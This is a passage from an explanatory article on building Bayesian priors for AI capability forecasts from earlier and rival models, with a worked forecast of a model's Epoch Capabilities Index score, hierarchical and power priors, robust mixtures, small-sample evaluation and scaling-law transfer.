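# Using earlier and rival AI models to set priors for capability forecasts

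## What it means to predict a new AI model from older and rival ones

Forecasting the capability of a new AI model means estimating how well it will do some kind of work before anyone has tested it, such as what share of a set of exam questions it will answer correctly or how long a programming job it can finish. The estimate starts from models that already have results. Developers of large language models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, can use their own earlier models and those their competitors have released. The new model is the target model of the forecast, and the models already measured are its source models. The capability parameter is the unknown number being estimated, such as a test score or a rate of growth.

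People need such forecasts partly because measurement comes late. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, notes in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) that many leading developers have committed to choosing safeguards according to measured capabilities, and safeguards take time to build. One run of METR's main evaluation takes at least a week or two, according to its running page of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and METR skips some releases entirely.

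### Prior, likelihood and posterior

In Bayesian statistics, a forecaster's prior is a probability distribution over the values the capability parameter might take, written down before she sees any result from the target model. It shows how surprised she would be by a result of 75 per cent, which a single forecast of 60 per cent does not.

Suppose the parameter is the target's true score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the score can only be 50, 60 or 70 per cent. Based on the source models, the forecaster gives these values prior probabilities of 25, 50 and 25 per cent. The new model then answers eight of ten benchmark questions correctly. The likelihood, which is the probability of that result under each candidate value, is about 4 per cent if the true score is 50, 12 per cent if it is 60, and 23 per cent if it is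 70. The forecaster multiplies each prior probability by its likelihood and rescales the three products to add up to 100 per cent, which gives posterior probabilities of 8, 47 and 45 per cent. Her expected score rises only from 60 to about 64 per cent, because ten questions are weak evidence.

If the trial had run to a hundred questions with eighty right answers, the same arithmetic would have put more than 99 per cent probability on a true score of 70. A true score of 80 fits that result better, but she had given it no probability at the start, and zero times any likelihood is still zero. Priors built from source models can fail in the same way when the older models all scored within a narrow range and the forecaster rules out scores outside it.

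Before the target model is tested, the forecast is just the prior, so it depends heavily on how much weight the source models get. A forecaster can give data from the source models less weight than the same amount of data from the target. She can also use partial pooling, which estimates each developer separately but pulls the estimates towards the group average. *Hierarchical Bayes meets hierarchical forecasting* (2026), a study of forecasting methods in general, reports simulations in which this pull brought little or no advantage where the separate models were already correct, and moved estimates away from the right answer.

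### Two measures of capability

A single benchmark separates models only while they score somewhere in the middle. Very weak models all get close to zero and very strong ones all get close to full marks, and models improve so fast that few benchmarks stay useful for long. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI progress, built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to get round this. It joins many benchmarks into one scale with the formula

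performance = σ(α[C − D])

Here C is the model's capability, which Epoch AI publishes as its ECI, and D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. The slope α sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise as models get better. The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When C equals D, the expected score is 50 per cent.

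A forecaster who correctly predicts a new model's ECI still needs a benchmark's slope to predict the model's score on it. Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 should score 59 per cent on WeirdML and 72 per cent on ARC-AGI. Raising a score from 20 to 80 per cent takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

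Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using its own priors, and then rescales the results so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. The only data in the fit are benchmark scores, so a forecaster who wants to use release dates, developers or training compute (the amount of calculation used in training) has to add them afterwards. Epoch AI admits that one number per model is a simplification, since a highly specialised model may get a low ECI and still be excellent in its own field.

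METR measures capability in units of human time. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, ranging from one-second decisions to jobs of around 30 hours. Skilled people did most of the tasks against the clock, and the geometric mean of the successful times became the length of the task. Models then tried each task about eight times. They worked inside a scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and feeds the results of its actions back to it. For each model the researchers fitted a curve:

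probability of success = σ(β[log h − log t])

In this formula, t is the time a human takes to do the task, and h and β are estimated from the model's successes and failures. A large β means that the probability of success falls steeply as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the model's 50 per cent time horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. Its horizon at 80 per cent reliability was about 15 minutes, and the same curve implies roughly a one-in-five chance of success on a four-hour task.

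A time horizon describes how hard a task the model can do, not how long the model spends working, which is usually much less than the time a human would need. A horizon measured on one kind of work also doesn't apply to other kinds. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software.

### What there is to forecast

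Forecasters look for four kinds of capability parameter, and the useful source models differ for each. One of the four is a scaling law, a fitted formula that links a model's score, or its loss (its average error in predicting text), to its size, data or training compute. Developers usually fit a scaling law on a model family, a group of models that share architecture, data and training recipe and differ mainly in size.

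| Capability parameter | Question | Most useful source models |
|---|---|---|
| Level | What will the target score? | The developer's latest models, and rivals released around the same time |
| Growth rate | How much do scores rise in a year? | A run of models over several years, from one developer or many |
| Lag | How many months after the leader will a developer reach the same score? | The leader's models, paired with the followers' models that later matched them |
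| Scaling-law coefficient | How much does ten times the training compute improve the result? | Smaller models of the target's own family |

The last row leaves out rivals because outsiders can't fit the formula without knowing a model's training compute. Epoch AI has far less information on training compute for closed models, especially recent ones.

Growth rates in AI capability tend to be easier to estimate reliably than the capability of any one model. Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of leading models doubled every 212 days between 2019 and early 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 171 to 249 days, and they trusted this growth rate more than any single model's horizon. If a set of tasks is unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the growth rate hardly changes. ErnestScribbler (2026) tested this in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*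 by treating the times humans took on the tasks as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the ordinary spread between people shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

Multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor doesn't necessarily make it harder for a model by the same amount each time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs without assuming that it does, and found that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A growth rate taken from models that crossed the 2-to-30-minute range will overestimate the horizons of the models that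 follow.

### The developer's own models and everyone else's

A developer's earlier models are the most likely to resemble the target, because the same people built them, often with related data and methods. But there are never many of them, and the oldest are very old by the standards of the field. In November 2026 OpenAI published one of the longest such records, the log-perplexity of 13 base models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. (Log-perplexity is a form of loss, so lower is better.) *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to this record. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Most of the 13 models therefore come from a period when it was falling about one seventh as fast as it has since.

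Including rival models makes the sample large enough to be useful. Epoch AI publishes ECI scores for 264 models, based on 59 benchmarks. But outsiders mostly don't know how the models behind those scores were trained. Developers treat pretraining metrics like those OpenAI released as trade secrets, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* found no equivalent from any other laboratory. Even invited inspectors cannot share much of what they learn. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, which then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers.

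That assessment also shows how much the choice of source models can matter. METR estimated how much faster Anthropic's models had been improving since October 2025 than before, on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Using only Anthropic's models, it got 1.9 times the earlier rate. With models from all developers in the fit, it got 1.4 times. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR offers two explanations. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. The second would be a developer effect, a lasting difference between one developer's models and what a relation fitted on all developers predicts. Someone forecasting Anthropic's next model would want to know which explanation is right, but cannot tell from these two estimates.

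### Exchangeability, and how it fails

Any use of source models assumes some form of exchangeability. Statisticians call a set of quantities exchangeable if shuffling them leaves their joint probability unchanged. The simplest case is independent draws from one distribution, as *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability* (2025) notes. For a forecaster, exchangeability means that nothing she knows gives her reason to treat the target differently from the source models.

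Taken literally, this assumption is false because newer models are generally better than older ones. Forecasters therefore remove the trend first, then apply the assumption to how far each model falls above or below the trend line for its release date. If past models fell within three points of the line, the new model probably will too, provided it doesn't differ from them in any other way that matters.

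A changed training method is one such difference. Developers first train a model to predict a huge body of text, which is called pretraining. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), regards most of the other methods as ways of harnessing the intelligence that pretraining produces. To make a reasoning model, developers also use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train the model to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, and the record ECI has climbed faster since.

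Reasoning broke the link between lower perplexity and higher capability that a forecaster might reasonably have learned from older models. Mint's *Explained* gives one of Pachocki's own caveats about perplexity, that reasoning drastically raises capability without lowering perplexity at all. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the newsletter writer thezvi sees little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, models almost three years apart, and credits nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time to reasoning and other training after pretraining. So even models from one developer may be trained less alike than their names suggest. It is unclear how far OpenAI's graph supports such readings. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that its shape is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI concedes that the held-out sample is small.

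The test can change while the training stays the same. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks by adding 73 and dropping 15. It also revised another 53, some of them with new human times. In March it corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a further update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with tasks that take people far longer than the old ones. METR had already called measurements above 16 hours unreliable on the previous suite. A horizon from 2025 can be compared with one from late 2026 only if METR has rerun the older model or re-estimated its result.

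Scaffolds vary too. Kwa and colleagues gave o1-preview and o1 a slightly different scaffold because both struggled with tools. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the benchmark results that Epoch AI collects from outside sources generally do not come from running different models with the same scaffold.

Selection is harder to spot because a table of results doesn't show which models are missing. Developers keep some models unreleased, and these can be their strongest. Anthropic's technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model put the company's speed-up at 1.7 times. METR later put it at 1.9 and attributed the higher figure to its inclusion of models that Anthropic had not yet released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The difference is small compared with the 95 per cent interval, which runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it may still change how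 a forecaster interprets the trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi grants that, on public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, at Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace, but he thinks the unreleased models rule that out.

Evaluators also select which models to include, and METR warns readers not to treat its list of time horizons as a complete record of the most capable models. Developers may report only their most flattering scores, so Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself and takes other scores from independent leaderboards.

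A trend line drawn only through record-setting models is a sensible guide to the next record but too high for an ordinary release. If ten models came out in the same season and their scores varied around a common average with a standard deviation of three ECI points, the best would be expected to score about 4.6 points above that average. That gap equals about four months of progress at the 14 points a year by which Epoch AI finds the record rising. A forecaster who knows only that a developer is about to launch a model does not know whether it will set a record or be an ordinary release.

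## Predicting GPT-6 Astra's capability score from earlier OpenAI models and from its rivals

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Two days earlier, Epoch AI had compiled a table of ECI scores from its data. The table shows what a forecaster could have known about Astra in advance. The forecasts below are illustrative calculations from that table. Except for Epoch AI's trend line, none was published before the release, and someone who already knows the outcome can easily make choices that bring a forecast closer to it.

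### Starting from OpenAI's own models

The obvious source models are OpenAI's main releases from GPT-5 onwards.

| Model | Release date | ECI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 149.6 | −0.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 153.3 | +3.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 156.5 | +3.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 158.7 | +2.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 161.1 | +2.4 |

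Scores rise by an average of 2.2 points from one release to the next, with a standard deviation of 1.6. Adding that average to GPT-5.6 Sol's score gives a forecast of 163.3 for Astra.

Even if OpenAI carries on as before, that forecast could be wrong because the next step will differ from the average step and because five steps are too few to estimate the average precisely. Together, these two sources of error give a standard deviation of 1.6 × √(1 + 1/5), or about 1.7 points. With so few data, a forecaster should also use Student's t distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal. The 90 per cent interval then runs from 159.6 to 166.9.

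Measuring the trend by time instead of by release hardly changes the forecast. OpenAI's main line gained 11.1 points in 336 days, or 12 points a year. At that rate, the 56 days between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra would add 1.8 points, for a forecast of 162.9. Including GPT-5.3 Codex, a February 2026 release that the table above leaves out, also gives 162.9. The forecast changes more if it is based on the "Pro" versions that OpenAI sells alongside some of its models. Their scores rose by an average of 3.8 points per release, and adding that to GPT-5.5 Pro's 161.7 gives 165.5. Forecasts based only on OpenAI's models can therefore range from 163 to 165.5, depending on which of those models the forecaster thinks Astra will resemble.

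The scores are estimates, and the table's 90 per cent interval for GPT-5.6 Sol (158.7 to 164.4) is wider than any of the steps. If the models' errors were independent, measurement error alone would make the recent steps scatter by around two points, but the last three steps are within a point of each other. This suggests that the errors are mostly shared, so if GPT-5.5's score is too high, GPT-5.6 Sol's probably is too. It is therefore safer to forecast how far Astra will score above GPT-5.6 Sol than to forecast its exact score.

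### Starting from the record holders

The alternative is to extrapolate from the record score, regardless of which company holds it. When Epoch AI drew up the table, the record holder was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June with a score of 162.5. The record has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived. At that rate it would rise another 3.3 points in the 86 days between the two releases, which gives a forecast of 165.8 for Astra.

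Epoch AI's own trend line gives 165.3 for the same day. The difference arises because Claude Fable 5 scored half a point above the line when it came out. Starting from that record assumes that the next one will also land half a point above the line. Unless there is some reason to think the trend has shifted, the line is the better starting point, because it doesn't assume that good luck will repeat.

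Epoch AI also publishes an interval around its line, from 162.0 to 170.8 on that date. It resampled its benchmark data 500 times, which gave 500 slightly different sets of ECI scores, and fitted a straight line through the record holders in each set. It then placed a Student's t distribution around each line to allow for the scatter of individual models. The published interval covers the middle 90 per cent of the 500 distributions combined. Unlike the interval from OpenAI's five steps, it therefore includes uncertainty about the scores as well as about the line.

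The interval is for the next model to set a record, but OpenAI's main releases mostly don't set records. None of the five that followed GPT-5 is on Epoch AI's list of record holders. In three cases, a Pro version released the same day scored higher, and GPT-5.6 Sol came out a month after Claude Fable 5 and scored lower. The last four main releases were between 1.5 and 2.1 points below the trend line at release. Subtracting their average shortfall of 1.7 from 165.3 gives 163.6, which almost exactly matches the prediction from OpenAI's own steps.

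The two forecasts therefore rest on different assumptions about whether Astra would be an ordinary OpenAI release or a record, and not really on different views of how fast AI is improving. A forecaster who thought the two outcomes equally likely should have centred her forecast on about 164.3 and given it a wider spread than OpenAI's steps suggest.

Ten of the 13 record holders that determine the trend line are OpenAI models, two are Google DeepMind's and one is Anthropic's. It is therefore not quite accurate to describe one forecast as based on OpenAI's models and the other as based on its rivals'.

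### What Astra scored

The first result, published on 16 September, appears on Epoch AI's *Alexander Barry*, a page listing work by the researcher who leads the index. Astra scored highest with 166, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. Epoch AI's separate page on Astra gives 167. Small differences like this are normal because, according to its *FAQ*, Epoch AI fits all the models together, so a new result for one can shift the scores of the others.

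The record-based forecast of 165.8 was almost exactly right. The forecast from OpenAI's main line was 2.7 points too low, partly because the index score of GPT-5.6 Sol, its starting point, had risen from 161.1 in the earlier table to 162. In the September results, Astra scored about four points above GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with a forecast gain of 2.2. The actual gain was large but not extraordinary, slightly more than the 3.7 points between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

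The forecast counts as a failure if we take the score to be 167, which is just above the interval's upper limit of 166.9, but not if we take it to be 166.

One outcome cannot validate either method. A score of 166 was roughly twice as probable under the record-based forecast as under the one from OpenAI's steps. A reader who began with no preference should now put about two-to-one odds on the record-based forecast, or about four to one if the right score is 167. Even those odds are too high, because nobody had to choose between the methods before seeing the result. A second comparison, using Claude Fable 5.1, is less favorable to the record-based method. Anthropic released that model on 1 September, making it the first to beat Claude Fable 5's record, and it scored about a point below the trend line for that date.

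A proper test needs many forecasts, all recorded beforehand and made with the same rule for choosing source models. New models to forecast keep appearing. By mid-November, according to Epoch AI's *Publications*, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 had taken the top two places.

### How much to borrow from a rival

Averaging the two forecasts does not justify a narrower interval, because the methods share many of their models and so their errors are not independent. Anthropic's Opus models provide cleaner outside evidence. From Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025 to Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, they scored 144.4, 150.0, 155.0, 155.9, 157.7 and 161.6. The mean gain over these five steps was 3.4 points, compared with 2.2 over OpenAI's five.

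We need to decide how much weight to give five Anthropic steps when predicting OpenAI's next one. Statisticians have worked on the same problem in clinical trials since the 1970s, because a trial can use a smaller control group if patients from earlier trials count towards it. *The Combination of Randomized and Historical Controls in Clinical Trials* (Pocock, 1976) lists conditions that those earlier patients should meet, including that they had the same standard treatment, that their results were assessed in the same way, and that their trial took place in the same organisation with largely the same investigators. Even when the conditions are met, the paper allows for an unknown bias between the old patients and the new ones. By these standards, OpenAI's earlier models are good historical controls for Astra, while Anthropic's fail the condition of coming from the same organisation.

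**The hierarchical normal model** gives every developer its own true mean step, θ, and assumes that these true means vary around a common average:

θ ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

Here μ is the average over all developers and τ² is the variance between them. Nobody observes θ directly. The mean of five actual steps estimates it with some error, whose variance is s². The model's estimate for OpenAI is then

θ̂ = (1 − B) × OpenAI's mean + B × the average of all developers, where B = s²/(s² + τ²)

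If τ is zero, all developers have the same true mean step, B equals 1, and OpenAI's record counts for no more than Anthropic's. Anthropic's models become irrelevant when τ is infinite, which makes B zero. Partial pooling applies for values of τ between these extremes.

For simplicity, we assume that single steps have the same standard deviation at both companies, estimated from the data as 1.8 points. The error in a five-step mean then has a standard deviation of 1.8/√5 = 0.8, so s² is 0.64. The two companies' means average 2.8 points. With τ = 0, the forecast for Astra is 161.1 + 2.8 = 163.9. With τ = 1, B is 0.39, OpenAI's expected step is 2.5 points and the forecast is 163.5. With τ infinite, the forecast returns to 163.3.

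The data aren't enough to determine which τ is right. The two companies' means differ by 1.2 points, and chance alone would often produce a difference that large even if both had the same true mean. Data from more developers would help, but only a handful have a long run of comparable models. In practice, the forecaster has to choose τ mostly from their own opinion about how much developers differ.

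**The power prior** takes a more direct route. Ibrahim and Chen (2000), in *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models*, proposed raising the likelihood of the older data to a power a between 0 and 1:

prior(θ) ∝ L(θ | source data)^a × initial prior(θ)

L is the probability of the source data for each possible value of θ, and the initial prior is whatever the forecaster believed before seeing any data. At a = 0 the likelihood becomes 1 everywhere and the source data drop out. At a = 1 they count in full. With normally distributed data, a power of one half has the same effect as throwing away half the observations while keeping their mean. So if OpenAI's steps count in full and Anthropic's get a power of 0.5, the five Anthropic steps count as two and a half:

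(5 × 2.2 + 2.5 × 3.4) / 7.5 = 2.6

The forecast for Astra is then 163.7.

*The Relationship Between the Power Prior and Hierarchical Models* (Chen and Ibrahim, 2006) shows that the two approaches can give identical answers with normal data. In this example the matching power is a = s²/(s² + 2τ²), so τ = 1 is equivalent to a power of 0.24. The choice between them depends partly on which number is easier to think about. Saying that Anthropic's data are worth a quarter of OpenAI's is easier to explain, but it is harder to check than the claim that developers' average steps typically differ by about a point, which a forecaster can test as more models come out.

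| Weight on Anthropic's steps | Forecast for Astra | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None (τ = ∞, a = 0) | 163.3 | 159.6 to 166.9 |
| About a quarter (τ = 1, a = 0.24) | 163.5 | 159.9 to 167.1 |
| Half (a = 0.5) | 163.7 | 160.1 to 167.2 |
| Full (τ = 0, a = 1) | 163.9 | 160.4 to 167.4 |

Going from no trust in Anthropic's data to full trust moves the centre of the forecast by only 0.6 points and narrows the interval by 0.3. Extra source models improve the estimate of the average step, but most of the uncertainty comes from how much a single step can differ from that average, and Anthropic's data don't reduce it. Deciding whether Astra would set a record affected the forecast about three times as much as deciding how far to trust Anthropic's data.

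The assumed variation between developers, τ, matters more for a developer with no scored models, because its forecast depends only on the common average and τ. Raising τ from 0 to 3 increases the standard deviation of a newcomer's predicted step from 1.9 to 4.1 points, but changes OpenAI's by less than 0.1.

### When the first results disagree with the prior

A forecaster has to fix τ or a before she knows whether the target resembles the source models. A robust mixture lets the first target results influence how much weight the source models get. Schmidli, Gsteiger and colleagues (2014) developed the idea for trials in *Robust Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors in Clinical Trials with Historical Control Information*. The prior is a weighted sum of two distributions, a narrow one from the source data and a wide one that says very little:

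prior = w × narrow + (1 − w) × wide

When a target result arrives, we update each part in the usual way and adjust w to give more weight to the part that assigned the result a higher probability.

Astra's scores on single subjects can show how this works. Epoch AI calculates separate indices for mathematics and software engineering, on which Astra scored 170 and 164. Suppose one of these scores had been the first result to arrive, and assume for this example that a single-subject index usually differs from the overall ECI by about three points. In the example, the narrow part is centred on 163.3 with a standard deviation of 2 and starts with 80 per cent of the weight. The wide part has the same centre and a standard deviation of 8.

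| First result | Weight of wide part afterwards | Updated forecast | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering, 164 | 10% | 163.6 | 1.8 |
| Mathematics, 170 | 30% | 166.5 | 2.7 |

A result of 164 matches what the source models led her to expect, so it halves the wide part's weight. After a result of 170, the wide part gains weight, and the forecast moves most of the way from 163.3 to the ECI that Astra eventually got. The forecast also stays wide, as it should when the prior and the first result disagree. With the narrow prior alone, the forecast after the mathematics result would have been 165.4 with a standard deviation of 1.7. An ordinary normal prior like this one gives the same standard deviation whether the result is 164 or 190, so a surprising result can't make the forecast less certain.

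The old models lose influence faster when a result is more surprising. A first result of 175 would have given the wide part 89 per cent of the weight.

But the mixture doesn't take into account why a result is surprising. Astra's mathematics score was far from the forecast mostly because Astra is better at mathematics than at other things, and only partly because OpenAI's earlier models were a poor guide. A forecaster who knew that the first results covered only one subject should have assumed a larger error for them, and would then have changed her mind less. It would have been a mistake to read 170 as a sign that the whole trend had broken, but the arithmetic doesn't rule out that reading.

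If the wide part is extremely wide, it gives every particular result a tiny probability, so it ends up with less weight than the narrow part even when the narrow part is badly wrong. In the example, replacing 8 with 100 would cut the wide part's weight after the mathematics result to about 5 per cent.

### Why the index itself assumes no trend

Epoch AI chose not to use priors from earlier models when it calculates the ECI, though they may be useful to forecasters. In November 2026 it replaced the method behind the scores above with a Bayesian one. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives every model the same prior for capability, a flat distribution from −50 to 50 on an internal scale, which Epoch AI later converts to ECI points. Every model therefore starts with the same expected score, regardless of its release date or developer.

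Epoch AI doesn't argue for this choice there, but there is a good reason for it. Suppose Astra's benchmark results alone had put it at 160, with a standard deviation of 1.7. If the index had used the trend line as a prior, centred on 165.3 with a standard deviation of 2.7, the published score would have been 161.5. The table would have shown Astra 3.8 points below the trend instead of 5.3, because its score would have depended partly on how fast earlier models had improved.

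If the index did this to every model, the scores would follow the assumed trend more closely than the models did, which would make them unreliable evidence about the trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, for instance, fitted several curves to the ECI and three other measures, and compared how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. A straight line would have had an unfair advantage if the index had pulled the scores towards one. A prior that grouped models by developer would cause a similar problem, because it would shrink the differences between developers that someone might want to measure.

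If a published score already included the trend, forecasters would also count the same evidence twice, because the calculations above add the trend to that score. The forecast would then look more certain than it was.

With a flat prior, models with little informative data get very uncertain scores. In the September table, which still used the older method, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max has a score of 143.8 and an interval that extends up to 157.8. Alibaba released it in September 2025, and no model scored that high until March 2026. Anyone who knew the release date would have ruled out the top of the interval, but the method ignores dates. The new method reduces this problem by including only models with at least four benchmark scores between 10 and 90 per cent.

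A flat prior doesn't remove the assumptions built into the scale either. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the size of an ECI point depends on modelling choices, just as the step from an IQ of 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. The forecast of Astra is open to this objection because it assumed that OpenAI's next 2.2 points would be as hard to gain as the previous ones. Epoch AI holds that equal differences on the index should in theory be equally impressive, though other things people care about need not rise in step with it. The post also argues that benchmarks partly depend on the models of their time, so an apparent acceleration may come from the measurement, which a flat prior would not correct.

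### Where the index does pool

For benchmarks, Epoch AI uses just the kind of hierarchical prior that it avoids for models. Besides its slope, every benchmark has a noise level, which determines how far scores scatter around the curve. Some benchmarks have few results, and on their own they would give wild estimates of both. So Epoch AI assumes that the slopes of all benchmarks come from one distribution, and learns from the data how spread out that distribution is:

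slope ~ LogNormal(0, τ_α)

A log-normal variable has a normally distributed logarithm, so giving the slopes this distribution keeps them positive. The spread τ_α works as τ did for developers. A small value pulls all the slopes close to the typical one, and a large value lets them vary widely. Since τ_α is unknown, it has its own prior (a hyperprior), centred on 0.5. At that value, about two thirds of benchmarks have slopes between 0.6 and 1.65 times the typical slope. Epoch AI has data on dozens of benchmarks, so it can estimate this spread much better than a forecaster can estimate the spread between two developers.

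The noise works in the same way. The prior for a typical benchmark centres on a standard deviation of 0.1, so a model expected to get 50 per cent will usually get between 40 and 60. Epoch AI makes the noise shrink near the ends of the scale, according to

standard deviation = 2σ√(p(1 − p))

where p is the expected score and σ is the benchmark's noise level. For a model expected to get 90 per cent, the same benchmark's standard deviation is 6 percentage points instead of 10.

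Pooling here assumes that benchmarks resemble one another, but it assumes nothing about whether later models are better than earlier ones, so it doesn't spoil the index as a measure of progress the way a trend in the capability prior would. It can still affect scores indirectly, because a benchmark's slope determines how many ECI points an extra correct answer adds.

### Pooling when there are few results

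The ECI draws on benchmark scores that usually summarise hundreds of questions. Evaluators testing a new model on long practical tasks often have far less data, mainly because a single task can cost hundreds of dollars in model usage, according to *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025). The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, built a statistical framework for this situation, which the paper presents as suitable for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points.

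The framework follows the way in which evaluation data are nested. A model attempts the same question several times, questions belong to subjects, and subjects belong to broader fields. The simplest version gives each attempt a probability p of success and models its log-odds:

log(p/(1 − p)) = overall level + effect of the field + effect of the subject + …

The method gives each set of effects its own distribution and estimates the spread from the data. As a result, a low score on one reasoning test lowers the estimate for other reasoning tests.

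Suppose a new model solves all three tasks in one subject and about 60 per cent of tasks in other subjects. The three successes alone suggest a success rate of 100 per cent in that subject. If the other results carry as much weight as ten tasks at 60 per cent, the estimate becomes (3 + 6)/(3 + 10), or 69 per cent. A hierarchical model makes the same kind of correction but estimates its strength from the data.

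The difference can matter in practice when a developer has promised extra safeguards above some score. Luettgau and colleagues point out that, with a threshold of 25 per cent, for example, it makes little sense to treat 24.9 per cent as harmless and 25.1 per cent as dangerous when the uncertainty is much larger than the gap. A posterior distribution gives the probability that the model's true success rate is above the threshold, and the developer can decide how high a probability it will accept.

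The institute tried the framework on public benchmarks. In a comparison of two models, the framework gave differences much like those from conventional t-tests, with more information about their size and uncertainty. The advantage was clearer when UK AI Security Institute researchers tested four models on GAIA, a benchmark of practical tasks for AI assistants. Models tended to solve a given task every time or never, which violates the usual assumption that all attempts have the same chance of success. A version that let the chance of success vary by task fitted the results better.

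HiBayES estimates a model's capability from its own results, so it becomes useful once the model has been tested, which is where the Astra forecasts stop. Luettgau and colleagues mention that the same equation could include the developer or model family as another level, since similar models might be expected to perform similarly. That level would combine a new OpenAI model's first ten results with earlier OpenAI models' results on the same tasks. An evaluator who wants to know whether the new model differs from its predecessors should also run the analysis without that level, for the same reason Epoch AI leaves developers out of the ECI.

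## Scaling laws carried over from one model family to another

The forecasts of Astra used no information about how OpenAI trained it. A developer planning its own model knows more, above all how large the model will be and how much text it will learn from. A scaling law turns those two numbers into a predicted loss. The most widely used formula, which Hoffmann and colleagues proposed in 2022, is

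L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss on held-out text, N is the number of parameters in the model (the values adjusted during training), and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The size term, A/N^α, shrinks as the model grows, and the data term, B/D^β, shrinks as the training data grows. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data, since no model can predict every next word. A and B set how large the two terms are, and α and β set how fast they shrink. E, A, B, α and β are the formula's coefficients.

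### What it costs to fit a new family

Fitting five unknown coefficients requires at least five measured losses, from models of different sizes trained on different amounts of text. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D calculations, so a model with a tenth of the target's parameters and a tenth of its tokens takes about 1 per cent as many. Using small source models therefore saves computation, but usually makes the predictions somewhat less accurate.

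In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025) studied how to get a usable fit with the least compute. They collected the losses of 485 models from more than 40 families, including open research models such as Pythia, OPT and OLMo, and estimated over 1,000 scaling laws. In each test they set aside the family's largest model, fitted the formula to the smaller ones, and compared the predicted loss with the actual loss late in the largest model's training. The best error was usually about 4 per cent. Doing much better is hard because retraining the same model from different random starting values can change the loss by up to 3.5 per cent.

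"A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation" considers five source models a safe number. A developer can get more out of each one by fitting to the losses recorded during training as well as the final loss. Losses from the very start of training are too erratic to use, and dropping the first 10 billion tokens cut the error for some families, including OPT and Pythia, from over 15 per cent to between 4 and 10 per cent. A single badly behaved source model can still spoil the fit, and cross-validation failed to identify such models in advance.

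A developer with a large budget can also train the target model itself for about 30 per cent of the planned run and extrapolate from there. Because the parameter count, N, is then fixed, the size term is constant and the developer has to extrapolate only the data term.

### Borrowing the size term from another family

All five coefficients differed between families, often widely. Even the rate at which extra data or parameters reduced the loss depended on the family. This seems to rule out using one family's scaling law for another.

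Choshen and colleagues tested the idea anyway by fixing A and α at values from an earlier study by Muennighoff and colleagues and fitting only E, B and β to the new family. This takes much less compute, because only A and α require models of different sizes. The other three coefficients can come from a single training run, since D grows during the run.

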